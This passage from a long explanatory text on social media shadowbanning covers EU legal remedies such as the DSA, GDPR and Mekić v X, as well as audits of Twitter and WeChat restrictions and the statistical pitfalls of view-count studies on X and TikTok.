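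TikTok's Account Check, introduced in 2024, covers the status of an account and its 30 most recent posts. TikTok also marks individual videos as ineligible for the For You feed, and their creators can appeal. Marking individual videos is more useful for explaining why one video failed than a warning about a whole account, which leaves the creator guessing, as Nadja Glatt of Omas gegen Rechts found on Instagram.

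A post that is eligible for recommendation on Instagram can still score so low that Instagram rarely recommends it. If the platform keeps its status page accurate, a clean page rules out the restrictions it covers, but not other causes of low ranking. It helps for authors to take a screenshot on the day they notice a problem, because a page showing current status may not show a restriction that has ended.

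### What an author in the EU can demand

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives authors a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them request the data a company holds about them. An author would normally use these rights in the following order.

1. Look for a statement of reasons. Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to send one when it restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. The article names demotion explicitly. The law's explanatory text adds shadowbanning and limits on access "by one or more recipients", so a restriction that affects only Dev can count. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts and the rule behind it, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it. Where relevant, it must also give the countries affected and the duration.

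2. If no statement has arrived, write to the platform's contact point for users. Article 12 does not allow platforms to rely solely on automated tools for this. The message should name the posts, include the results of any searches from unconnected accounts, and ask directly whether the platform has restricted them.

3. Complain to the platform about the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to do so, free of charge, and bars the platform from deciding the complaint by automated means alone. On this point the law goes well beyond what Twitter offered in 2023, when authors could send feedback about a label with no guarantee of a response.

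4. Take the dispute to an independent settlement body, which a national regulator has certified. Article 21 makes this free or nearly free for users, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. Its decision does not bind the platform. The user may also go to court.

5. Request personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The platform normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. An author can ask for every label on the account and its posts, with start and end dates, any limits by country or viewer, and any scores the platform has stored. There is no need to wait for the other steps to fail before sending this request.

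The data request is the most promising of these options for someone who has received no notice, because a complaint or a settlement case needs a decision to challenge. The request is unlikely to produce a list of everyone who saw Ana's posts, since that would reveal other people's data. But Dev could request the record of what the platform showed him, and he and Ana could compare their records.

Article 17 covers restrictions that a platform imposes because a post is illegal or breaks its terms, but not a low ranking given because the platform predicts the viewer would be bored. Leerssen's distinction between demotion and ordinary relevance ranking therefore matters in practice, because a platform that treats a penalty as part of relevance may conclude that it doesn't have to explain it. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, but only in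 general terms.

The law also exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content. A platform might rely on this exemption after labelling a post as spam, as X labelled the two posts in the July report. The exemption should not apply to an ordinary message that the software mislabelled, but the message's author may never learn that there was anything to dispute. Bax reads the law as saying, on its face, that an EU user should get a statement of reasons when X scores their reply 0 and labels it. Bax also concludes that the DSA did not oblige X to publish its prompts.

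### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, used both laws against X. In October 2023 he shared a news article about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Other people later told him that they could not see his replies or find his account in search suggestions. X had not told him about any restriction, and his attempts to get an explanation failed. He sued in Amsterdam, where the district court ruled on two cases in July 2024.

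In the first ruling, which concerned his data, the court treated the shadowban as an automated decision that had significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for work. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, so the court ordered X to supply more information and set a penalty of €4,000 a day if it failed to comply.

In the second, the court found that X had broken its contract with Mekić, who paid for a Premium subscription. X pointed to a clause in its terms that allowed it to limit access to its service, but the court considered the clause unfair to consumers. The court also found that X had breached Articles 12 and 17 of the DSA because it had not provided an adequate point of contact or a proper statement of reasons. Mekić's compensation came to less than €2.

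Mekić discovered the restriction through what other people saw on their screens, much as the previous section recommends, and then used the law to help establish what had happened. About nine months passed between the post and the rulings. The award was small, so few people would bring such a case for the money.

Another author might not get the same result, because these decisions came from a first-instance court and do not bind other judges. Someone who posts for fun might also struggle to show that a shadowban had a significant effect. They would then have a weaker claim to an explanation of the logic behind it, but would still have a right to the underlying personal data.

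In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the position of people who do meet the test. In a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria about an automated credit check, it held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in terms that person can understand. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. The reasoning is not specific to credit, so a platform could not refuse a request like Mekić's simply by invoking secrecy.

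In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse data requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A platform could raise that objection against an author who wants evidence for a dispute about reach.

### The EU's public database of restrictions

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. The entries leave out personal data, so Ana could not look herself up by name. Researchers can use them to study what platforms declare, including demotions.

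*The DSA's Transparency Database*, by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, examines all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted to the database in its first 100 days. The types of restriction differed substantially between platforms. The paper also compares the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and finds many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data.

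Those differences make any overall percentage for demotion hard to interpret, because it mostly reflects the practices of whichever platform files the most entries. If one platform files 99 million removals and 1 million demotions, and a smaller one files 500,000 of each, demotions make up about 1.5% of the combined entries but half of the smaller platform's.

A low share may also mean either that a platform seldom demotes posts or that it demotes them often and classifies the practice as ordinary ranking. Researchers cannot tell which from the database because it contains only what platforms chose or felt obliged to declare. To estimate how many demotions are missing, a researcher would need to take an independent sample of demoted posts and check how many had a matching statement.

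### Outside the EU

An author elsewhere may face the same restriction with far fewer ways to question it. No US federal law gives users an equivalent of Article 17. California has required platforms to file reports about their moderation, and X's *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2024 describes restricting posts by, for example, excluding them from search results and trends. Such a report confirms that the practice exists, but an author cannot use it to find out what happened to a particular post.

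Data-protection law sometimes helps. After Brexit, the UK kept a right of access to personal data similar to the EU's, and Californians can request the personal information that many large companies hold about them, including inferences. South Africa restricts some automated decisions, but Bax doubts that a visibility label on a reply would affect someone seriously enough to be covered.

X's terms send disputes with users outside the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association to Texas courts, under Texas law. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), X added arbitration in October 2026 as a fallback if those courts cannot be used. The cost of suing in Texas would deter almost anyone with a claim as small as Mekić's, so these users depend mainly on voluntary tools such as Under the Hood, which X can change or withdraw.

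### What silence proves

How much an author can learn from not receiving a notice depends on how reliably the platform sends notices. In the previous section's illustration, 96 restricted accounts and about 29 unrestricted ones had both a drop in engagement and a failed search, so an account with both signs had a 77% probability of being restricted. Suppose the platform notifies 70% of restricted users and never sends a notice by mistake. About 29 of the 96 restricted accounts would receive no notice, and neither would the 29 or so unrestricted ones, so the probability for an author with both signs but no notice would fall to about 50%. If the platform notified only 10% of restricted users, the probability would fall only to 75%.

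Nobody outside the platforms knows the true rate, and it probably varies with the type of restriction. A platform may reliably announce that it has withheld a post in one country but not disclose that it has lowered a post's ranking score. For an EU author, silence could mean that there was no restriction, that the platform regards the restriction as ordinary ranking, or that the platform has breached Article 17. A specific written denial is stronger evidence than silence, particularly if it names the post and the dates, because the author can check it against screenshots and a later data request. A general statement such as "We do not shadowban" is much weaker evidence unless the platform defines "shadowban".

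## Checking large numbers of accounts for hidden restrictions

Nobody outside the platforms knows how often they restrict accounts without notice, so researchers have tried to measure it. They automated checks like the ones Ana can make on her own account and ran them on thousands or even millions of accounts. The main studies used data from 2016 to 2021, and X has since closed off much of the access the Twitter studies relied on. The results describe the platforms as they were in those years, but the methods are still useful to anyone planning a new audit.

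### Designing a yes-or-no test

These audits use yes-or-no tests, such as whether an account appears when a stranger searches for its exact username. They work best when the answer should be the same for every unrestricted account. A search for an exact username should find the account, whereas a search for "cooking" will leave out thousands of cooks for ordinary reasons.

Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2021), in *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States*, describe four restrictions that a tester could look for on Twitter:

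| Restriction | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Suggestion ban | The account does not come up as someone types its name into the search box |
| Search ban | The account does not show up in search results |
| Ghost ban | Other people cannot see the account's replies in a conversation |
| Reply deboost | The replies appear only after a click on "show more replies" |

A tester's own settings can affect the results. In *Testimony of Carlos Monje* (2019), Twitter's policy director said that the accounts that went missing from the site's search suggestions in 2018 stayed visible to anyone who had switched off the search quality filter. An auditor should run each search with the filter both on and off.

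Errors matter a great deal when restrictions are rare. If a test flags a share $q$ of all accounts, catches a share $s$ of the restricted ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the true share of restricted accounts is

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a test flags 2.34% of accounts, catches 90% of restricted accounts and wrongly flags 1% of unrestricted ones. The true share of restricted accounts is about 1.5%. Testing every flagged account again a few minutes later removes most false alarms caused by momentary faults. Testing again after several weeks shows how long restrictions last.

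An audit can estimate the overall rate of hidden restrictions without checking millions of accounts, and how the auditor chooses the accounts matters more than how many there are. If the true rate is 2%, a random sample of about 3,000 accounts will usually give an estimate within half a percentage point.

### Restrictions among 2.5 million Twitter profiles

Erwan Le Merrer, Benoît Morgan and Gilles Trédan ran the largest of the Twitter audits, described in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*. In April 2020 they collected more than 2.5 million profiles and checked them for suggestion, search and ghost bans. They used snowball sampling, which starts with a few accounts and follows their interactions to others. Their starting accounts were French members of parliament, famous users, bots and randomly chosen users. This gave them many small networks, including 947 around the random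 users.

The share of restricted profiles ranged from 0.50% around the deputies to 2.34% around the random users. Around the bots it was 1.98%, or 23,358 of 1,179,949 profiles. (The paper's text gives these counts for famous users, but its table gives them for bots.) The bots' networks include everyone the bots interacted with, and many of those accounts may belong to ordinary people, which could explain why the rate was lower around bots than around random users.

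The 2.34% figure is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole, because a snowball sample favours people who interact a lot, even when the starting accounts are random. Each person an account replies to gives it another chance to enter the sample, so someone who only reads has almost no chance of being included.

The number of profiles also makes the rates look more precise than they are. Accounts in the same network tend to resemble one another, so each extra account adds less information than an independent one would. The effective sample size is the number of accounts divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of accounts in each network and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If the networks had 700 accounts each and a correlation of 0.05, the 1.18 million profiles around bots would provide about as much information as 33,000 independent ones.

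### Could a bug explain the restrictions?

When people found restrictions, Twitter sometimes blamed bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues tested the simplest version of this explanation, in which a bug hits every account with the same probability, whatever happens to the accounts around it. The number of restricted accounts $X$ in a network of $n$ accounts would then follow a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

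If every account had the same 2.34% chance of being restricted, a network of 703 accounts would contain about 16 restricted ones on average, with a standard deviation of 4. One network of that size contained about 319, or 45%. The probability of at least that many by chance is less than 1 in $10^{300}$.

Searching hundreds of networks for the most extreme one will turn up some high counts of restricted accounts by luck, but nothing close to 319. Even if all 947 networks around random users had 703 accounts each, the chance that any of them would contain 40 or more restricted accounts would be below 0.1%.

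The researchers then tried a contagion model, borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which restrictions spread between accounts that interact. In a simple version, each account has a small probability $p_0$ of a restriction from the start, and each restricted contact passes its restriction on with probability $\beta$. An account with $k$ restricted contacts then has the following probability of being restricted:

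$$1-(1-p_0)(1-\beta)^k$$

For example, if $p_0$ is 1% and $\beta$ is 5%, an account with no restricted contacts has a 1% chance of being restricted, and an account with ten has a 41% chance. Most networks would then contain few restricted accounts and some would contain many, which is closer to what the researchers found.

The contagion model fitted the data better than uniform chance did. In the simple version above, uniform chance is the special case in which $\beta$ is zero, so adding contagion could not make the fit worse. The size of the improvement is good evidence that restrictions cluster, but it doesn't show that they spread. Suppose one spammer runs 300 accounts that promote one another. A filter that assessed each account separately, without using data about its contacts, could restrict nearly all of them. To distinguish spreading from similarity between connected accounts, researchers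 would at least need to test the same accounts repeatedly and see whether an account's contacts were restricted before it was.

Bugs can also affect accounts in clusters. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told a U.S. Congress hearing in 2018 that its software had unfairly filtered 600,000 accounts out of search suggestions and latest results. The software had used the behaviour of an account's followers as a signal, so two accounts with many of the same followers would have tended to disappear together, although Twitter had not intended to hide either. The binomial test rules out a bug that affects accounts at random, but it does not rule out a bug that affects accounts with shared followers.

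The test cannot show political bias either, because it does not compare accounts by their politics. Twitter's own figures on the 2018 fault don't settle that question. Monje testified that only 53 of the 600,000 accounts belonged to US politicians, and that these were ten Republican members of Congress and campaign accounts from across the political spectrum. Politicians are a tiny share of all users, so they would be a tiny share of the affected accounts even if the fault had hit one party much harder. It would be more useful to compare the share of Republican politicians affected with the share of Democratic ones.

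### Which US accounts Twitter restricted

*Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, came closer to testing for bias because it compared restricted accounts with unrestricted ones. The researchers used location-tagged tweets to find 30 users in each of 1,607 counties, about half the counties in the US. They sent the usernames to Shadowban.eu, a website that ran the four tests in the table above. They did this five times in June and July 2020 and a sixth time in June 2021. The first four runs covered about 10,000 users each and the last two about 50,000, though some of those accounts no longer existed.

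This sample represents the country better than a snowball sample would, but it leaves out people who never tag their location and, without weighting, counts a small rural county as heavily as Los Angeles. It also excludes accounts that Twitter had suspended, so it can't measure the harshest treatment.

Of the 41,092 accounts that still existed, 6.2% had at least one kind of ban in at least one run. The published version of the study, *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), uses about 25,000 accounts and describes shadowbans as relatively rare.

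The 6.2% is higher than any of the rates from April 2020, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Jaidka's team included reply deboosts and counted any account that failed a test even once. If Twitter had restricted a new random 1% of accounts in each of six runs, the total would have been about 5.9%, compared with 1% if it had restricted the same accounts every time. False alarms add up in the same way, so a test that wrongly flagged 1% of accounts in each run could produce a similar total even if Twitter had restricted no accounts. An auditor should report the rate for each run, the total across runs, and the share of flagged accounts that failed again.

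The 2021 results also show why it is unwise to combine every kind of restriction into one number. The table gives the direction of each statistically significant link, with the other traits held constant:

| Trait | Suggestion ban | Search ban | Ghost ban | Reply deboost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bot-like | More likely | More likely | More likely | Less likely |
| Verified | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
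| Older account | Less likely | Less likely | No clear link | No clear link |
| More political posts | Less likely | No clear link | No clear link | More likely |
| More uncivil posts | No clear link | Less likely | Less likely | No clear link |

Political posting was associated with fewer suggestion bans but more reply deboosts, so an audit that combined these columns could conclude that it made no difference.

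The most consistent result is that verified accounts were less likely to be restricted. At the time, verification meant that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a notable person or organisation. Twitter may have protected these accounts from its filters, or the accounts may have behaved less like spammers. The results for offensive language are less certain. The 2021 version found no clear link between offensive language and reply deboosts, but in the published article Jaidka and colleagues report that accounts posting offensive tweets were more likely to have their replies moved down. They found the same for accounts that posted about politics, on both the left and the right.

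Jaidka and colleagues found that hashtags such as #BLM and #Pride were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021. Twitter may have changed a rule, but other explanations are possible. For example, the 2020 runs took place during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, when many people were posting unusually often, and frequent posting was also linked to some bans. One run in 2021 is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

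Jaidka and colleagues found little evidence that Twitter was more likely to shadowban right-wing accounts after controlling for incivility, bot-like behaviour and network size. This finding compares accounts with similar scores on those measures, so left-wing and right-wing accounts could still have been shadowbanned at different rates overall. If the software that rated incivility gave higher scores to one side's way of speaking, controlling for those scores could also hide a real difference in treatment.

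### Messages that some WeChat users never receive

The clearest evidence that a platform treats people differently comes from WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A chat app should deliver every message to every member of a group, so a missing message cannot be the result of ranking. An auditor who controls both the sending and receiving accounts can find missing messages by comparing their screens.

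Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested a Chinese chat app for blocked keywords in 2016, using two accounts registered to Chinese phone numbers, one to a US number and one to a Canadian number. The researchers sent 26,821 keywords that other Chinese apps had blocked from the Chinese accounts to a group chat. To save time, they put many keywords in each message. If a message did not arrive, they split its list in half and tried again until they found the cause.

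Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) reports that 174 keywords or keyword combinations caused WeChat to block a message. Some terms triggered blocking only in combination. WeChat delivered "six four" (a reference to the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre on 4 June), "student" and "democracy movement" separately, but blocked a message containing all three. In earlier tests WeChat had shown a warning, but by 2016 it notified neither the sender nor the other members of the chat, so they could discover the blocking only by comparing their chat logs.

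WeChat's filter applied to users who had signed up with a Chinese phone number, even after they moved abroad and even after they linked a foreign number. Citizen Lab could not tell whether WeChat had designed it this way or overlooked it.

A later experiment on WeChat showed a clear case of personalized suppression. In late 2019, the researchers used a Canadian-registered account to send politically sensitive images to a group with one other Canadian-registered member and one Chinese-registered member. WeChat withheld 49 of 60 new images from the Chinese-registered account, according to Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020). The researchers found no censorship in chats between foreign-registered accounts.

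WeChat was also evidently analysing files that foreign users sent to one another and using the results to censor users in China, though nobody could see this on a screen. When the researchers sent new copies of the image first to a group with only Canadian-registered members, and a minute later to the mixed group, WeChat withheld all 60 from the Chinese-registered account. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

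To confirm this, the researchers made 20 harmless images with the same digital fingerprints as 20 sensitive ones. WeChat delivered all the harmless images to the Chinese-registered account when the sensitive ones had never been sent, but none of them when Canadian-registered accounts had exchanged the sensitive ones first. Citizen Lab also requested its own personal data, but the request did not reveal the analysis. Testing with accounts registered in both countries can therefore uncover practices that a data request misses.

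Keyword tests also have limits, because they can find only the blocked words that someone thinks to try, and those words change over time. In August 2016 WeChat blocked a combination of words about a strike in the city of Lianyungang, but by November it no longer blocked that combination. A single round of tests would have missed the block or made it look permanent.

### What auditors can still test

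In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its API, the interface through which software requests its data. Access to 1 million tweets a month, previously free for academics, now cost $5,000, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). In a survey of 167 researchers, more than 100 projects had stopped or changed, and about half of those surveyed worried about legal action for studying the platform. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas, who worked on the survey, discussed it in CJR's *Q&A* (2023).

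Several methods used in large audits stopped working at once. Jaidka's team had found its users in Twitter's 1% sample of public tweets and scored how bot-like they were with Botometer, which depended on the API and stopped working. Twitter also closed its search to logged-out visitors in April 2023, according to Vumetric's *Twitter now forces you to sign in to view tweets* (2023). By July, logged-out visitors could open a single tweet but could not see its replies, as MobileSyrup (2023) confirmed. Auditors could therefore no longer use a logged-out browser to test for search bans, ghost bans or reply deboosts.

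Websites still offer the same four checks for X. *How to Tell if You're Shadowbanned on Twitter/X* (Kolbassen, 2026) promotes one such tool. SocialCal, which offers another, says without evidence that its search check is about 95% reliable. If X restricted only 2% of accounts, and the check were 95% accurate for both restricted and unrestricted accounts, nearly three-quarters of the accounts it flagged would be unrestricted. An auditor could test such a tool by recruiting people who have X's Under the Hood report and comparing the tool's results with the report's labels for the same dates.

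Smaller audits remain practical, since checking 3,000 accounts by hand would take about 50 hours at a minute each. Drawing a random sample without the API is harder, because accounts that come up in search have already passed one of the tests. Jaidka's team had another audit in progress in April 2025. Delivery tests like Citizen Lab's don't need an API because the researchers control every account, but a platform may ban accounts it catches testing its filters.

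None of these tests can detect most down-ranking. They show whether someone who looks for an account can find it, but most people read what the feed shows them. If X moved Ana's posts from fifth place to five-hundredth in every follower's feed, she would have almost no readers but would still pass all four tests, because her name would come up in search and strangers could see her replies. The reply deboost test does measure ranking, but only whether a reply within a conversation falls above or below the "show more replies" prompt.

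An auditor who checks from only one account can miss a restriction that applies only to certain viewers. Citizen Lab found WeChat's image restriction because it already suspected that the country of registration mattered, and tested accounts registered in both China and Canada. If the researchers had tested only with Canadian-registered accounts, every image would have arrived.

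## Comparing reach from public view counts

Down-ranking that search tests miss still lowers a post's view count. X and TikTok display view counts, so an outsider can compare them across thousands of posts. These counts reflect losses at every stage, from fetching to display, so an auditor doesn't have to know in advance which kind of restriction to look for. But they also reflect every ordinary reason a post might do badly.

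The auditor collects view counts, adjusts them for audience size and compares groups of posts or accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether they contain a link or which side of a dispute they take. The usual adjustment is to divide by followers:

$$\text{views per follower}=\frac{\text{views of the post}}{\text{followers of its author}}$$

A post with 400 views from an author with 1,000 followers has 0.4 views per follower. A post with 4,000 views from an author with 100,000 followers has only 0.04, although it got ten times as many views.

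### Posts with links on X

Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, applied this measure to two collections of posts from X. One covers military aid to Ukraine between November 2022 and March 2023, and the other covers the 2024 US presidential election. Without replies, reposts and quotes, they had 1.8 million original posts about Ukraine and 7.2 million about the election. The table gives the median views per follower:

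| What the post contains | Ukraine | US election |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| Link to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Link to an unclassified website | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| Link to other content on Twitter | 0.097 | 0.029 |
| Link to another social platform | 0.150 | 0.024 |

The median post without a link got about 7.5 times as many views per follower as the median post with a news link in the Ukraine data, and 4.7 times as many in the election data.

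The researchers found no comparable gap between political camps. They inferred each user's side from the prominent accounts the user reposted or replied to, then averaged the scores of each user's posts. On military aid, the median was 0.118 for supporters and 0.136 for opponents. On Trump, it was 0.049 for supporters and 0.048 for opponents. Users with low scores also did not tend to interact with other low scorers, with a highest correlation of 0.13. Le Merrer and colleagues had found that Twitter's account restrictions clustered, but an account can have low views per follower without being restricted.

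Galeazzi and colleagues also concluded that X did not target particular topics, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the Ukraine data, posts that criticized US military support had a median of 0.072, and reports of events in the war had a median of 0.143. The researchers treat these medians as close, but the first is about half the second, a difference that would probably matter to an author.

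Galeazzi and colleagues think X's algorithm systematically penalizes links. They consider differences in user interest a much less likely explanation, because the gap appeared in both debates and for every kind of link. Two statements by Elon Musk partly support this view. He said the algorithm tries to maximize time spent on X, so links get less attention because people click away (Axios, *Musk says X discourages links in posts*, 2023). In November 2024, he advised users to put links in a reply, which "just stops lazy linking" (The Washington Times, 2024).

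Those statements are consistent with a deliberate penalty, but also with a ranking model that learned to favour other posts. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* (2026) reports that the code X published in January 2026 had no rule against links. The model predicted 19 kinds of engagement but not clicks on external links. Someone who leaves X through a link is less likely to like the post or reply to it, so the model could learn to rank posts with links lower without anyone at X deciding to penalize them.

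In July 2026, Musk was asked whether X still penalized links and replied "We haven't for over a year", according to PPC Land's *X drops year-old link penalty, Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform* (2026). Even if X no longer applies a deliberate penalty, the learned preference could remain.

Neither explanation accounts well for the low view counts of posts that link to other content on Twitter. Those links keep readers on the site, but the posts still got 61% fewer views per follower than posts without links in the Ukraine data, and 48% fewer in the election data. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between the people who post links and those who don't.

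### How 67 TikTok accounts became half a million observations

Ibrahim and Girmay show that comparing view counts can be badly misleading. They tracked 67 political TikTok accounts from 3 to 28 April 2026, about three months after users accused TikTok of censoring political videos. They chose accounts on both sides of three topics: ICE, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers.

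The researchers recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, collecting 556,946 readings, and measured reach as views per thousand followers. Three AI models voted on which videos were about the chosen topics and classified 940 of the videos that way. The researchers assigned each video's political side based on the account that posted it, so a model that misread a video's politics could not put it on the wrong side. Only 21 videos, from 11 accounts, were about ICE, which was too few to support a conclusion.

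On the other two topics, the anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian sides appeared to get less reach. But the strength of the evidence depended on the unit of analysis, which is whatever the auditor counts as one independent observation. These are the p-values for the same comparison:

| Unit of analysis | Trump | Israel/Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly reading | Too small for the software to represent | $6.7\times10^{-147}$ |
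| Video | $4\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0004 |
| Account | 0.71 | 0.81 |

An auditor who pooled the hourly readings would report overwhelming evidence of suppression, while one who compared accounts would report none. The account is the right unit of analysis because the researchers selected accounts and assigned each to a side. Counting every reading separately is called pseudoreplication. Weighing ten men and ten women a thousand times each would produce 20,000 readings from only twenty people.

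To test the methods, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly shuffled the accounts' political labels 3,000 times. Shuffling removes any real connection between an account's side and its reach, so a sound test should find a statistically significant gap in about 5% of the shuffles. The account-level test found one in 4%, but the pooled test found one in 95%. The pooled test would therefore almost always have reported a gap, even if TikTok had treated the two sides identically.

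### The design effect

A short calculation shows how little the extra readings were worth. Suppose an auditor takes $m$ readings of one video. Each reading has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two readings have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

Inside the first pair of brackets, $m\sigma^2$ is the variation of the readings themselves, and the other term comes from the $m(m-1)$ ways to pair one reading with another. If the readings were independent, $\rho$ would be zero and the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Correlation multiplies that variance by the design effect:

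$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The same correction reduced 1.18 million Twitter profiles to about 33,000 in the previous section. The TikTok study had 173,050 readings of the 940 relevant videos, or about 184 per video, with a correlation of 0.98 between readings of the same video. The design effect is $1+183\times0.98\approx180$, so the 173,050 readings were equivalent to about 960 independent ones. Reading each video 184 times instead of once added only about 2% to the information.

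The design effect also explains most of the false alarms. A test that ignores a design effect of 180 underestimates the standard error (the typical size of a chance gap) by a factor of $\sqrt{180}$, or about 13. It should flag only gaps of at least about two standard errors, but it flags gaps as small as 0.15 true standard errors. Even if the videos were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 88% of the time. Videos from the same account also resemble one another, which helps explain why the actual false alarm rate was 95%.

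For the same reason, even 960 is too high for a comparison of the two sides. The Trump comparison had 389 videos from 31 accounts, or about 12.5 per account. If videos from the same account had a correlation of 0.5, those 389 videos would provide about as much information as 57 independent ones. Adding more accounts would have improved the comparison, but taking more hourly readings would not have.

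### Account size, video age and language

The sides also differed in ways that affect views regardless of how TikTok treats their politics. Dividing views by followers assumes that an account with ten times the followers should get ten times the views. In the Trump data, such an account got only about 5.4 times as many, so its views per follower were 46% lower. In the Israel/Palestine data, follower numbers made almost no difference to views. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, so if both got the same number of views, dividing by followers would make the pro-Palestinian account appear to have 72% less reach.

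An auditor can avoid this problem by using a regression on the logarithm of followers to estimate how views rise with follower count, rather than assuming that they rise in proportion.

Video age also distorted the comparison. When tracking began, the typical pro-Israel video was 128 hours old and already had many of its views, while the typical pro-Palestinian video was less than an hour old. Pooling the hourly readings therefore compared older videos with new ones. Ibrahim and Girmay repeated the account comparison using only videos they began tracking within 24 hours of posting, and again found no significant gap.

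The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly Arabic videos, while the pro-Israel accounts posted almost none in Arabic. A difference in reach could therefore come from the size and habits of the Arabic-speaking audience. Among English-language videos alone, the pro-Palestinian accounts had slightly more views per follower, but chance could easily have produced that gap ($p=0.42$). If TikTok had restricted Arabic videos in particular, the English-only comparison would have missed the restriction.

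### How large a gap the study could have missed

The researchers measured the gap between the sides with Cliff's delta, which depends only on rank, so one viral account cannot dominate it. To calculate it, one pairs every account on side A with every account on side B:

$$\delta=\Pr(A\text{ is higher})-\Pr(B\text{ is higher})$$

Delta is 1 if every account on side A has more reach than every account on side B, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if each side has more reach equally often. The Trump comparison had 17 accounts on one side and 14 on the other, which makes 238 pairs. Its delta was 0.08, so the pro-Trump account had more reach in about 54% of pairs. For Israel and Palestine, delta was 0.06 in favour of the pro-Israel side.

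Among individual videos, the deltas were 0.40 and 0.24. Pseudoreplication makes a p-value too small but does not change delta, so it cannot explain why the gaps shrank at the account level. A likelier reason is that accounts had between 1 and 164 relevant videos, so the busiest counted 164 times in the video comparison but only once in the account comparison. If TikTok restricted mainly the busiest accounts, weighting accounts equally would partly hide the restriction.

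The 95% confidence intervals exclude a pro-Trump advantage above a delta of 0.49 and a pro-Israel advantage above 0.51, both large effects. If the natural log of views per follower is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on each side, a delta of 0.5 means one side typically gets 2.6 times the reach of the other. Halving one side's reach would produce a delta of only about 0.38, which the study does not exclude. Reach probably varies more than this assumes among accounts of such different sizes, in which case even larger penalties could have gone undetected.

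A further analysis, which adjusted for followers and video age, was no more precise. It estimated that pro-Trump videos got 2.3 times as many views as comparable anti-Trump ones, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6 times as many. The study is therefore strong evidence that the pooled result was an artefact, but weak evidence that TikTok treated both sides alike.

The study did have enough data to detect a large difference in how audiences reacted. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view (deltas of 0.51 and 0.64). Ibrahim and Girmay think a more engaged audience explains this better than suppression does. But higher engagement per view isn't evidence against every kind of suppression. If TikTok showed a video to followers but not to strangers, the average viewer would be more interested, and engagement per view could rise.

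The account comparison also cannot reveal whether a single post was suppressed, because the researchers used each account's median video. If TikTok hid the most popular of an account's 21 videos from everyone, the median would move by only one place in the ranking.

Restrictions that affect only some viewers are even harder to find this way, because TikTok's public view counts are worldwide totals. A rule that demoted all political videos equally would also leave no gap in views between the two sides.

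### Rechecking the link study

Galeazzi and colleagues tested the effect of links by treating each post as an independent observation. This exaggerates the precision of their result, but much less than in the TikTok study. The 1.8 million Ukraine posts came from 583,803 accounts, an average of about three posts each. Even with a design effect of 100, they would be equivalent to about 18,000 independent posts, more than enough to rule out chance as the cause of a gap this large.

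A more serious problem is that the posts with links may have come from different kinds of accounts than those without. Suppose news outlets get 0.03 views per follower on every post and ordinary users get 0.25. Outlets include links in 90% of their posts, and ordinary users in 10% of theirs. If each group writes half of all posts, the median post with a link gets 0.03 views per follower and the median post without one gets 0.25. That is close to the gap in the Ukraine data, even though adding a link doesn't affect anyone's reach in this example.

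The study shows signs of this problem. Some of the lowest scores in the election data came from a few very active accounts that mostly shared news. One averaged 38 posts a day, 97.5% of them with links. The researchers suggest that X may penalize such accounts further, but followers may just ignore most of what these accounts post. The researchers also argue that every kind of link had lower views, but a difference between accounts would produce the same result.

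A comparison within accounts would be more convincing. For each author who published posts both with and without links, an auditor could calculate the difference in views between the two kinds, then average the differences across authors. This would control for audience size and language but not for what the posts say, which is why Ana's experiment chose at random which posts would carry a link.

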